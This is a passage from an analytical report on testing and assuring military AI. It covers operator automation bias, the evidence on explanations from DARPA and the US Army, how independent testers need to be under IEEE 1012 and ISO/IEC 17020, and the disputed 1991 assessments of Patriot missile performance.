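Explanations raised the acceptance rate from 90 to 96 per cent but left the team's score unchanged. The general formula is:

team's correct answers = AI's correct answers + wrong answers corrected − right answers lost

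In both columns, the corrections and losses cancel out, so the operators add nothing to the AI's own score of 160. With explanations, they are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accepted 94 per cent of right answers and 75 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 97.5 per cent and 90 per cent, a gap of 7.5 points. A better explanation might lead them to accept 152 right answers and only 20 wrong ones, which would raise the team's score to 172, or 86 per cent.

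The equal scores can also hide a difference in harm. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as losing a right one, the total harm is 30 × 5 + 10 = 160 units without explanations and 36 × 5 + 4 = 184 with them. But if there are many possible answers and operators correct only half of the wrong ones they reject, the team gets 155 right without explanations and 158 with them. The explanations then help slightly because operators reject fewer answers.

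A trial of this size would be too small to show whether explanations change how often operators accept wrong answers. Even if explanations had no effect, a gap as large as 30 versus 36 accepted out of 40 would occur by chance about one time in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 75 to 90 per cent, a tester needs about 100 wrong answers in each group. If the system is wrong in one case in five, that requires about 500 cases per group, and more if the same few operators judge them all.

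A tester could save time by planting extra errors, but operators who see many errors may become more vigilant than they would be in service. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The tester could also run a long session with realistic error rates to measure how much the extra errors change operators' vigilance.

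The score also leaves out vehicles that the detector misses. Explanations are attached to the detector's boxes, so they cannot help an analyst find a tank the detector missed, and an analyst who spends time studying them has less time to search the rest of the image.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists the questions DARPA wanted users to be able to answer, including why a system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error. Some research teams built models whose structure people could follow. Others changed neural networks so that they also learned features useful for explanation, or experimented with a finished model to infer a simpler approximation of it.

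Eleven teams developed the tools, and the US Naval Research Laboratory led the evaluation. DARPA originally planned to test the tools on two shared problems, one for an intelligence analyst and one for the operator of an autonomous system. It then let the teams study a wider range of problems, and the laboratory scored the quality of each team's user study. The wider range produced evidence from many fields but made it harder to tell which method works best.

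About 12,700 people took part in the studies. Turek reports that 10,800 of them worked without supervision, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Most were therefore probably not military operators. He summarises the main findings as follows:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that do not.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
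- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting them can make performance worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raises trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The third finding is the most encouraging, because the main purpose of an explanation is to help people when the AI is wrong. But Turek's slides don't give the size of this effect, so a buyer can't use them to predict how many more false marks analysts would reject. The findings about preference and trust are weaker evidence, since Shymanski and colleagues found that people also like poor explanations.

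*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's final study, which used a small game built in the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants first did the whole task themselves, then used an AI helper without explanations, and then used it after seeing explanations. They could choose when to use the helper, which had real strengths and weaknesses, so they had a reason to learn about both. This is a good design for measuring reliance, but participants also gained practice at each stage. A tester who copies it should add a group that gets the same practice but never sees an explanation.

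The programme's tools also helped developers. Turek describes a method from the University of California, Berkeley, that compares the evidence behind a model's decision with the evidence it used in training. The method raised accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent without help from an operator. In another project, people with an explanation tool were better at finding deliberately corrupted models than the best automated systems were in September 2020.

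Later reviews suggest that the wider field has not tested explanations very thoroughly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) examined 97 studies with human participants and found that such evaluations were still sparse and used few ideas from psychology or social science. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds that studies tend to use different tasks, users, explanations and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

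### The US Army's transparency experiments

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory studied how much an operator should see. They divided the information into three levels: what the software is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain the prediction is.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested these levels in 2016. Thirty participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, because the agent lacked information that the participants had. As participants saw more levels, they made better choices and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

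Another experiment from the same year shows that giving operators more information can make them perform worse. Julia Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a three-vehicle convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right 66 per cent of the time. Participants who could see the agent's reasoning did better and showed less automation bias than those who could not. But a third group, given even more detail, did worse and showed more automation bias than the group that saw only the reasoning.

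These experiments are closer to military work than a chess lesson, and they measured decisions as well as opinions. But their agents were wrong more than a third of the time, which gave operators frequent reason to stay alert. The results may not carry over to a system that errs once in 100 recommendations.

### Automation bias among the public and cadets

People can rely on a system too much or too little, and either can be fatal. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?*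 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

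The people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a half-day introduction to AI could make some operators more likely to over-rely on it, so an army should test them after training as well as before. The result for experts is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

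Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent respectively.

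The difference may be due to West Point's training, but the study cannot prove that. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft when practising, against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but people who can do a task well have less reason to change their answers.

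They also report that the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These figures are less certain. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so cadets should have received advice in about 524 easy rounds. The paper describes counting only the rounds where the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, yet the results include 516. If the count also includes rounds where the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept that answer would appear to have rejected correct advice. The true rate of rejection could then be much lower than 44 per cent.

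The experiment also tested whether telling people how thoroughly the adviser had been tested affected their reliance on it. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to justified confidence. But the adviser was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on an uninformative label. A summary of test results could improve their decisions if it is accurate, or mislead them if it is exaggerated.

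Participants in these experiments also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An analyst using the vehicle detector usually sees the box first and may never form an independent opinion. The army could ask analysts to classify a sample of objects before the boxes appear. This would encourage independent checking and show how often analysts and the detector disagree.

Studies from 2026 often measure people's intentions instead of their actions. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) reports on 392 trials in which 56 people answered questions about videos with help from an AI model. When a person's trust rose one unit above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose about 15-fold, with a plausible range of 7 to 31. But participants rated trust and delegation in the same session, and they only stated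 what they would delegate. The paper presents the result mainly as a reason to study what people actually delegate.

### The trial with British medics

In October 2025, British and American scientists ran a trial with medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. It was part of DARPA's In the Moment programme, which studies whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities. According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the programme's decision-making software, while another company, CACI, designs and runs the evaluation.

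In the trial described in Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers first measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, such as whether they would treat an injured attacker before a victim or favour a patient from a similar military background. An AI system then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. Participants reviewed the lead medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

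Dstl says the findings will inform its research on teams of people and AI, but it does not appear to have published any results. McVay's CACI presentation on the programme as a whole, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that alignment predicts trust and that alignment on several attributes predicts delegation.

Even if the British results agree, they will not show that delegation is safe. The scenarios had no correct answer, so nobody can count how many right and wrong decisions the medics accepted. A system could apply a medic's priorities and still miss internal bleeding. Participants also thought they were judging a person, so the trial can't show how willing they would be to delegate to something they knew was a machine. The army would need a separate trial with known injuries, openly labelled AI and a count of the errors that medics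 catch.

### Whether to require explanations

The UK Ministry of Defence holds that performance matters more than explaining individual decisions. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues in detail for a similar view. He points out that many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, use no AI, and that simple AI is easy to explain. For opaque models, he argues that explanations mainly help the people who design them or investigate faults. Soldiers need to know when a system will work and when it won't, which they can learn through training. He compares this with animals in combat roles, whose handlers can predict their behaviour without being able to explain it fully.

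Wood also warns that explanations may make users think a system is less likely to make mistakes. He thinks close teamwork between people and machines matters more than explanations when soldiers use these systems, though he does not oppose research on explainable AI.

DARPA's results partly support him, since some of its clearest measured gains were for developers and testers. The comparison with animals is weaker, because a handler may work with the same dog for years, while an update can replace a model overnight. If a detector makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases, an analyst may also never see enough mistakes to learn when they happen. The army would have to supply that knowledge through test reports and training on known failures.

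Other writers argue that people with military responsibility need reasons for an AI system's outputs. Browne and Bailey say leaders and operators must understand why a system recommends something, especially when the stakes are high. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that commanders who cannot explain an AI system's conclusion may not meet their doctrine's standards of justification. *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card produced with Dstl, summarises a 2018 argument by Heather Roff and David Danks that predictability is enough for simple tools, but that operators of systems that adapt need to understand something like the system's values and dispositions.

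Governments have not settled how well commanders need to understand AI systems. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza are already challenging commitments that commanders should understand these systems. It attributes this to the nature of the technology, the use of off-the-shelf products and the lack of clear guidelines on how much commanders need to know.

We can test both positions using the invented vehicle detector. If it flags 1 per cent of the 20 buses it sees each day, it flags a bus about once every five days. If analysts reject 90 per cent of those flags, one gets through about every 50 days. These rates can inform the risk owner's decision, but they can't help a commander judge a particular box.

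An explanation may add little to an analyst's judgement of whether a detector is right. Suppose 90 per cent of the boxes a detector draws around suspected military vehicles are right, so the odds that a box is right are 9 to 1. Analysts find the explanatory heat map convincing for 90 per cent of right boxes and 75 per cent of wrong ones. A convincing map multiplies the odds by 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the chance that the box is right from 90 to about 91.5 per cent. Suppose instead that analysts have a separate source, such as a radio intercept, which indicates military activity for 80 per cent of real military vehicles and 2 per cent of other objects. If its errors are independent of the detector's, a positive result multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the chance from 90 to 99.7 per cent.

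The commander needs reasons to believe that the vehicle is a lawful target, which are different from the reasons the model drew a box around it. The UK Ministry of Defence says that when AI in a digital system advises an operator, teams should identify alternative sources of information and where they came from. This probably supports a commander's judgement more than a heat map would. If no other source is available, the commander should know that the decision depends on the detector's error rate in those conditions.

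The case for explaining individual outputs is stronger for investigators than for operators. After a strike on a bus, investigators have days rather than seconds, and can rerun the stored image with different parts covered. If the score drops sharply when they cover the roof rack, the developers can test whether other buses with roof racks are also at risk. Overall test results could not reveal the roof rack's effect. The findings may still be uncertain, but investigators can check them against more images before anyone relies on them.

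A blanket requirement for "explainable AI" would therefore be a mistake, because a supplier could meet it with heat maps that make analysts less careful. The army should instead require the supplier to give everyone who relies on the detector a plain account of its tested limits. It should also require enough stored data for investigators to replay any decision. It should put explanations on the analyst's screen only if a trial shows that they help analysts reject more wrong marks without rejecting too many correct ones.

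## Deciding how independent the tester must be

The supplier of the vehicle detector could run most of the tests described so far. Its engineers know the software best, but the company loses money if the detector fails. The army's programme office has a milder conflict of interest, because it has promised to deliver a detector by a certain date. The army therefore has to decide who else should test the detector, and how independent that tester should be of the supplier and the programme office.

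### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual definitions come from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation from a professional body for engineers. IEEE (2025) published the current edition. In the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divides independence into three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the testers did not help to build the system. They form their own view of the problem and use their own tools, or check any tools they share with the developers.
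- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the test budget, so the developers cannot spend it on something else.

A tester can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office had managerial independence because it reported to the head of the centre, not to the Shuttle programme, but it lacked financial independence because part of the money for its checks came from the programme. A programme that helps fund its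 own checks can weaken them by paying for fewer, without overruling any findings.

The same could happen to the vehicle detector. Testing the claim about buses needed about 153 flights. Suppose an outside laboratory plans all 153, but the programme office pays for only 40. The laboratory can still choose which 40 to fly and report the results honestly. But on the earlier assumptions, 40 flights without an error would show only that the detector flags fewer than about 4 per cent of buses, and the army wanted 1 per cent.

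IEEE requires only that the testing budget be held outside the development organisation. The National Academies committee wants it held outside the programme office as well. The committee's rule is better for defence, because a programme manager under pressure to deliver may want to cut testing, just as a developer may.

IEEE describes five common arrangements:

| Form | Who tests | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
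|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | A separately managed and funded team that works beside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

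The second row is debatable. IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the testers have their own budget, but the National Academies committee points out that the testers' money and instructions come from the same organisation that directs the developers. If the main contractor can set the size of the test budget, a separate account gives little protection.

### What the inspection standard adds

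ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect things such as lifts and gas cylinders. It was not written for military AI, but it is stricter than IEEE 1012 about an inspector's other business interests. The edition published on 27 March 2026 replaced the standard's three types of inspection body (A, B and C) with two, Type A and Type non-A. According to *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), a bulletin from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, accreditations to the old edition lapse on 27 March 2029, so buyers will see both sets of labels until then.

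NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from an Australian accreditation body, sets out the new rules. A Type A inspection body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar items that compete with them. It also may not belong to a legal entity that does. A non-A body may do these things if it separates inspection from its other work. Normally, the same person may not both design and inspect an item.

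Accreditation bodies have interpreted Type A strictly. Under the old edition, European Accreditation held that a company that inspected gas cylinders, filled them and supplied them to customers did not qualify. The company finished each inspection before filling the cylinder, but it still had an interest in the cylinder passing. A government inspectorate can qualify if it does not make, buy or use what it inspects.

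On this reading, an army's own test unit would probably be non-A for the vehicle detector, since the army buys and uses it. So would a company that sells a rival detector. The two have very different interests, so the army learns little from a bidder's claim to be "non-A". The army should ask who appoints the testers, who pays them and what else their employer sells.

People also move between developers and testers, especially in a small field such as military AI. European Accreditation says freelance inspectors must meet the same conditions as permanent staff. It sets no fixed waiting period for someone who used to design similar items. Two years may be enough in some cases but not in others. The inspection body must show that the person no longer does design work.

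### Comparing the available testers

The developer has complete access to the model and can test a new version the same day. Its main weakness is that its testers may share the designers' assumptions. If everyone at the company assumes a military vehicle has tracks or a gun, they may never test the model on an unarmed lorry. NASA reports that fresh analysts with new methods found serious problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station long after both had entered service, although its best engineers had worked on them. This evidence is drawn from NASA's experience with its own independent testing programme, and it does not separate the effect of independence from that of the new methods.

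A separate team in the programme office can correct for some of those assumptions. But the team's managers are also responsible for the delivery date, and they can move its staff to more urgent work.

Government test organisations are further removed. In the United States, each service has an operational test agency with its own management. But Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 makes the programme manager responsible for providing the resources for testing, so these agencies have a problem similar to the Johnson Space Center's. The agencies may reuse data from the contractor's tests if the data pass a formal scoring process. That saves money, but the agencies' conclusions then depend partly on tests that somebody else designed. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write software and a different one check it.

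Commercial assessors can specialise. Advai, the contractor for Britain's AI Model Arena, makes printed patterns that can cause a drone's software to mistake a van for a tree. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study by the defence ministry's innovation fund, says the ministry has funded the company's work since 2020. Advai's products include a system that retrains models in the field, although its motto is "We don't make AI - we break it". If Advai sold that system for the vehicle detector, it would be maintaining the detector and could not also inspect it as a Type A body.

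Federally funded research centres are American non-profit organisations, such as MITRE, that work for government under long-term agreements. US procurement rules give them wider access to government and supplier data than ordinary contractors get, and require them to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) list MITRE's AI laboratory among the models Britain could consider. They think such a laboratory could work quickly because it has defence specialists available, but that it would become a bottleneck if demand exceeded its capacity. A centre that helped a programme write its assurance case should not assess that case. University-affiliated research centres have similar long-term agreements.

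| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but may not know the battlefield | None | Shared with development |
| Separate team in the programme | Good, if the contract provides it | Varies | Mostly technical | Small, and managers can reassign it |
| Government test offices and laboratories | Classified data and ranges; supplier data depend on the contract | Strong in field trials, uneven in AI | Separate management, but programmes often pay | Short of specialists |
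| Commercial assessors | Limited by clearances and contracts | Often strong in AI, but hard for a buyer to verify | Separate from the developer, but may sell related products or want repeat work | Can grow if contracts last |
| Federally funded research centres | Wider than ordinary contractors get | Technical and defence knowledge | Free of commercial rivals, but reliant on government sponsors | Can become a bottleneck |

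### How many testers there are

On 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required and that made it harder to field good systems quickly. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Cutting 48 posts could not save that much, so most of the savings presumably came from contracts for outside analysis and support.

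The order did not repeal any of the office's legal duties. The office oversaw more than 200 programmes before the cut, so its staffing fell from roughly one person for every two programmes to fewer than one for every four. It can partly make up for this by taking programmes off its oversight list, but it is more likely to drop a small AI programme than a bomber, which the law requires it to oversee.

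The order's defenders can fairly say that the services' own agencies run most of the tests and kept their staff. The cut mainly reduces the number of people who check those agencies' plans and conclusions. Losing these checkers matters more for AI than for established weapons, because fewer people in the services have experience designing AI tests. The staff totals also don't show how many of the remaining 46 people can judge a learned model.

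Britain relies more on a contractor. QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 of the defence ministry's sites, and in May 2025 the ministry announced a £1.5 billion contract for this work, which it said would secure 1,200 jobs. Those jobs cover equipment testing in general, so the figure doesn't reliably indicate how many are for AI specialists. The ministry also has its own unit for experiments and trials. Officials and others interviewed by Karner and colleagues praised "pockets of excellence" in defence testing but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature".

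techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the technology industry's trade association, says the ministry has more than 400 AI initiatives under way. It describes Britain's testing organisations as fragmented and too poorly resourced for the scale of procurement. The article gives no staff numbers, and the association's members may benefit from more spending on assurance. Still, if each initiative needed one specialist for three months, 400 of them would take 100 specialists a full year.

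### Why defence buys outside assurance, and why it buys little

Karner and colleagues wrote their study at the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed public documents and held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies.

Interview research has found that defence and security organisations want assurance because errors can kill people, because policies such as JSP 936 require evidence, and because buyers need to check suppliers' claims. Some interviewees complained that suppliers who vouch for their own products are marking their own homework. But most of the reasons for hiring outsiders concern capacity rather than independence. Government teams lack skills, time and money, and some interviewees think hiring a contractor is cheaper than building test facilities.

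An army that hires an assessor because it has no AI specialists also has nobody who can tell whether the assessor is any good. A certification scheme for AI assurance providers could fill this gap. Britain does not have one yet, though the government plans to create one. Karner and colleagues found that buyers who cannot judge the available companies often adapt their existing in-house processes instead.

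Other obstacles on the demand side include slow procurement and confusion about what "assurance" covers. Much of the British funding for military autonomy will not arrive until 2027. Secrecy further narrows the choice of testers, because many projects can only use cleared staff or companies approved to hold classified material. One interviewee would not trust a process entirely outside government control.

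On the supply side, assessors often cannot see the training data or learn how the military will use a system. Official guidance seldom specifies which standard to test against. Contracts may end after a pilot, which makes it risky for a small company to hire specialists. Some companies concentrate on the most advanced general-purpose models, while defence needs people who can test many other kinds of AI.

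Karner and colleagues cite an estimate that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, and a government projection of up to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall. Both figures cover all industries, so neither shows how much assurance defence will buy. Their study also draws on only 15 interviews, so it is better at identifying obstacles than at ranking them.

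Government can also do some or all of the assurance itself. One British intelligence organisation built its own assurance process before a market existed, and uses external tools only for specialist tests. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, gives models both a technical and a policy review, and has published the software it uses to manage them. Karner and colleagues also describe a mixed arrangement in which government sets the thresholds, companies test against them, and government then validates the result. This arrangement would suit the vehicle detector if the army keeps enough specialists to set the thresholds and question the report.

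### QinetiQ's assessment of cyber-defence agents

QinetiQ has described acting as the independent evaluator of AI agents that Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash Consultancy developed and trained. The agents defend a military communications network against cyberattack. The work was part of a four-year programme for Dstl.

The evaluators first ran the agents in PrimAITE, a simulated network with several kinds of user and two types of attacker, then moved the best performer to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. They measured how well the network's users could still achieve four mission objectives, rather than just counting blocked attacks. They compared the results under three conditions: no attack and no defence, an attack alone, and an attack with the agent trying to restore the network. They also checked whether the agent disrupted the users when nobody was attacking.

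That last check could decide whether an agent is worth having. Suppose 95 per cent of messages normally arrive on time. An attack cuts this to 60 per cent, and the agent raises it to 85. On days without an attack, however, the agent blocks some legitimate traffic and only 90 per cent arrive, a loss that a test including only attacks would miss. The agent gains 25 percentage points on a day with an attack and loses 5 on a day without one, so it does more good than harm only if attacks occur on more than one day in six.

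QinetiQ's evaluators also built tools for interpreting the agents' behaviour. They found that the networks were configured differently in the two environments, and concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. These findings are useful to a developer, but QinetiQ's account contains no scores, so a buyer cannot tell how well the agents worked or how much their performance changed in the more realistic environment.

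The evaluators were technically independent because other companies had trained the agents. But the agents were trained and first tested in the same simulator, PrimAITE, so an error in it could have misled both the companies and the evaluators. IEEE allows shared simulators where a second one would cost too much, if the testers check them for errors that could hide faults. The second environment partly provided that check, although only one agent reached it.

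Managerial and financial independence are harder to judge. QinetiQ calls the programme its own and says it delivered the project in collaboration with the three developers. It had developed the evaluation process that the project was meant to demonstrate, so it had some interest in the project going well. This is acceptable for a research demonstration. Before using such an agent on a live network, the ministry should have an evaluator who reports to the risk owner and has no stake in the programme.

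### Matching independence to risk

IEEE grades software from level 1 to level 4 by how bad an error would be and how often the conditions that contribute to it arise. It says that level 4 systems generally need the classical form, with all three kinds of independence, and that the modified form is suitable for level 3. The following rule extends that idea to the lower levels and adds a direct line to the risk owner.

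| Worst result of an undetected error | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| Death or mission failure, in conditions that arise at least occasionally | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Death or mission failure in rare conditions, or lasting injury or major damage in occasional ones | Technical and financial, with reports going straight to the risk owner |
| Minor harm or wasted time | Separate testers at the developer, with the army repeating a sample of tests |

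IEEE's grades overlap, so a team can choose level 3 or 4 for a deadly error in conditions that arise "occasionally". A programme short of money will tend to choose 3, so somebody outside the programme should approve the lower grade. Similarly, NASA's head of safety weighs any request to relax the agency's requirement for independent testing. The team should also ignore untested safeguards when it sets the grade.

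The army can apply the rule to each claim separately. An error in the claim about buses could kill civilians, so a fully independent team should test it. The supplier can measure the detector's processing time itself, and the army can repeat the measurement in an afternoon. An independent assessor could check the claim that the detector stops marking at dusk by choosing the day and place of a flight and watching the supplier's crew carry it out. Treating the claims separately costs much less than testing them all independently. But if the same model later went into a missile's seeker, the army would have to grade every claim again.

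### The case against more independence

Independent testing takes longer. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that it valued independent checks, but that the further testers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach developers. Such delays could make the results useless for software that changes often. If the supplier updates the detector every four weeks and an outside team needs six weeks to test it, the supplier will have replaced each version before the team finishes testing it. The army would have to slow the updates or have the outside team test only the most important claims each time.

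The integrated form reduces the delay. The testers keep their own managers and budget but sit with the developers, review unfinished work and report problems at once. They lose some technical independence, since people who discuss a design every day may come to accept its assumptions. A programme could use such a team during development and bring in different people for the final test.

Outside testers also cost more. They need clearances, equipment and time to learn the system, and they may repeat tests that the developer has already done well. If the extra money comes out of the test budget, the army could get a very independent test with too few flights to support its claims.

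The most difficult objection is that independence makes testers more willing to report faults but does not by itself give them the knowledge to find any. Suppose the detector has ten serious faults. The developer's testers find eight but, under pressure to deliver, report only five. An outside team finds six and reports them all. The army learns of one more fault from the outside team, but if the developer's testers had reported seven, it would have learned more from them.

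The outside team can recover much of the lost knowledge if the contract requires the developer to hand over its fault log, failed tests and list of known weaknesses. The team should write its own test plan before reading these records, so that the developer's view does not limit where it looks. It can then add tests for anything it missed.

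## What university researchers have delivered as testers of defence systems

The army could also ask a university to test the vehicle detector. Universities employ many machine-learning specialists and seldom sell products that compete with a supplier's. But some earn a lot from defence contracts, and their researchers often cannot see classified data. Both problems affected two disputes over missile defence. Neither dispute was about a modern learned model, but their central questions, such as who chose the data and how much of it the assessors saw, also matter for the detector.

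### The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles defended Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf once put Patriot's record at 33 successes out of 33, and President George Bush put it at 41 out of 42.

The Army later reduced its claimed success rate for Patriot from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). The last figure combines success rates of 70 per cent in about 28 engagements in Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent in about 16 in Israel, or about 26 successes out of 44.

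The Patriot programme office carried out the Army's two official studies, with technical help from Raytheon, the manufacturer. The studies had little data. Most Patriot units ran without recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders could cause malfunctions. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, often after the craters had been filled in. The Army also treated finding no ground damage as evidence of success, so a poor search could raise the success rate.

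Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), could see the classified data. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud, such as Patriot fragments in the wreckage, in about 9 per cent of the 44 engagements (about four), and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent (about seven). Steven Hildreth, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only "one warhead kill".

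#### Measuring misses on television footage

In *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT used news footage of many of the engagements, evidence that the Army had left out of its assessments. They had no access to the Army's classified scores, and neither the Army nor Raytheon had commissioned their study.

The footage was crude. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud travelling at 2 kilometres a second moves about 67 metres between frames. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to destroy its target, so the footage could not distinguish a hit from a near miss. Lewis and Postol therefore looked for misses too large to be hits:

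1. They measured how far the Scud moved on the screen from one frame to the next. This distance is one jump.
2. They found the first frame that showed the Patriot's explosion, and measured the distance from the centre of the fireball to the Scud in jumps. Call this number N.
3. The Patriot could have exploded at any time since the previous frame, so the Scud could have moved by up to one jump since then. The true miss distance was therefore at least N − 1 jumps.

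They counted an attempt as a clear miss only if N was at least 3. This meant that the Patriot exploded at least two jumps from the Scud, or about 130 metres at that speed. At an altitude of 3 kilometres, air resistance had slowed the Scud and shortened a jump to about 33 metres, but the miss was still at least 66 metres. The camera's angle made little difference to N. The Patriot flew at the Scud almost head-on, so an oblique view shortened the jump and the miss by about the same proportion.

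Of up to 32 attempts they could examine this way, 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they checked what happened next. Usually an object came out on much the same course, and in several cases the footage showed a flash when it reached the ground. They also added engagements with less complete footage, for which they relied mainly on ground flashes and reports of damage. In total, they scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one uncertain case and no destroyed warheads.

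The Army never published its score for each Scud, but its total of 26 successes contradicts these results. If 28 of 44 engagements failed, at most 16 can have succeeded. The results are compatible with the auditors' finding of four kills with strong evidence, because those four could have been among the 15 engagements that Lewis and Postol did not score. If the filmed engagements were typical, 28 failures in a row would rule out a success rate above about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But they were not a random sample, because camera crews filmed what they could see from places such as hotel roofs.

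#### The criticism of the video method

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), a letter to a member of Congress, reports that experts from universities, industry and government thought the footage could not show how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Test ranges film Patriot at 120 to 250 frames a second, and broadcasters may have spliced shots of different engagements together. The auditors relied on these experts and did no technical review of their own. An Army study at White Sands Missile Range reached a similar conclusion, but it mostly used edited news broadcasts, whereas Lewis and Postol used uncut tapes where they could.

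Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on a panel appointed by the American Physical Society, examined nine criticisms. They agreed that slow, two-dimensional footage cannot measure a miss distance precisely. But the imprecision does not matter if the miss is many times larger than the distance at which a Patriot can destroy a Scud.

A more serious criticism was that the bright object on the screen might have been part of the missile's body rather than the warhead, since Scuds often broke up as they fell. Lewis and Postol answered this by timing the fall. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead takes about 10 seconds to reach the ground, while an empty fuel tank or piece of the body takes 25 to 50. The leading object fell at about the speed of a warhead.

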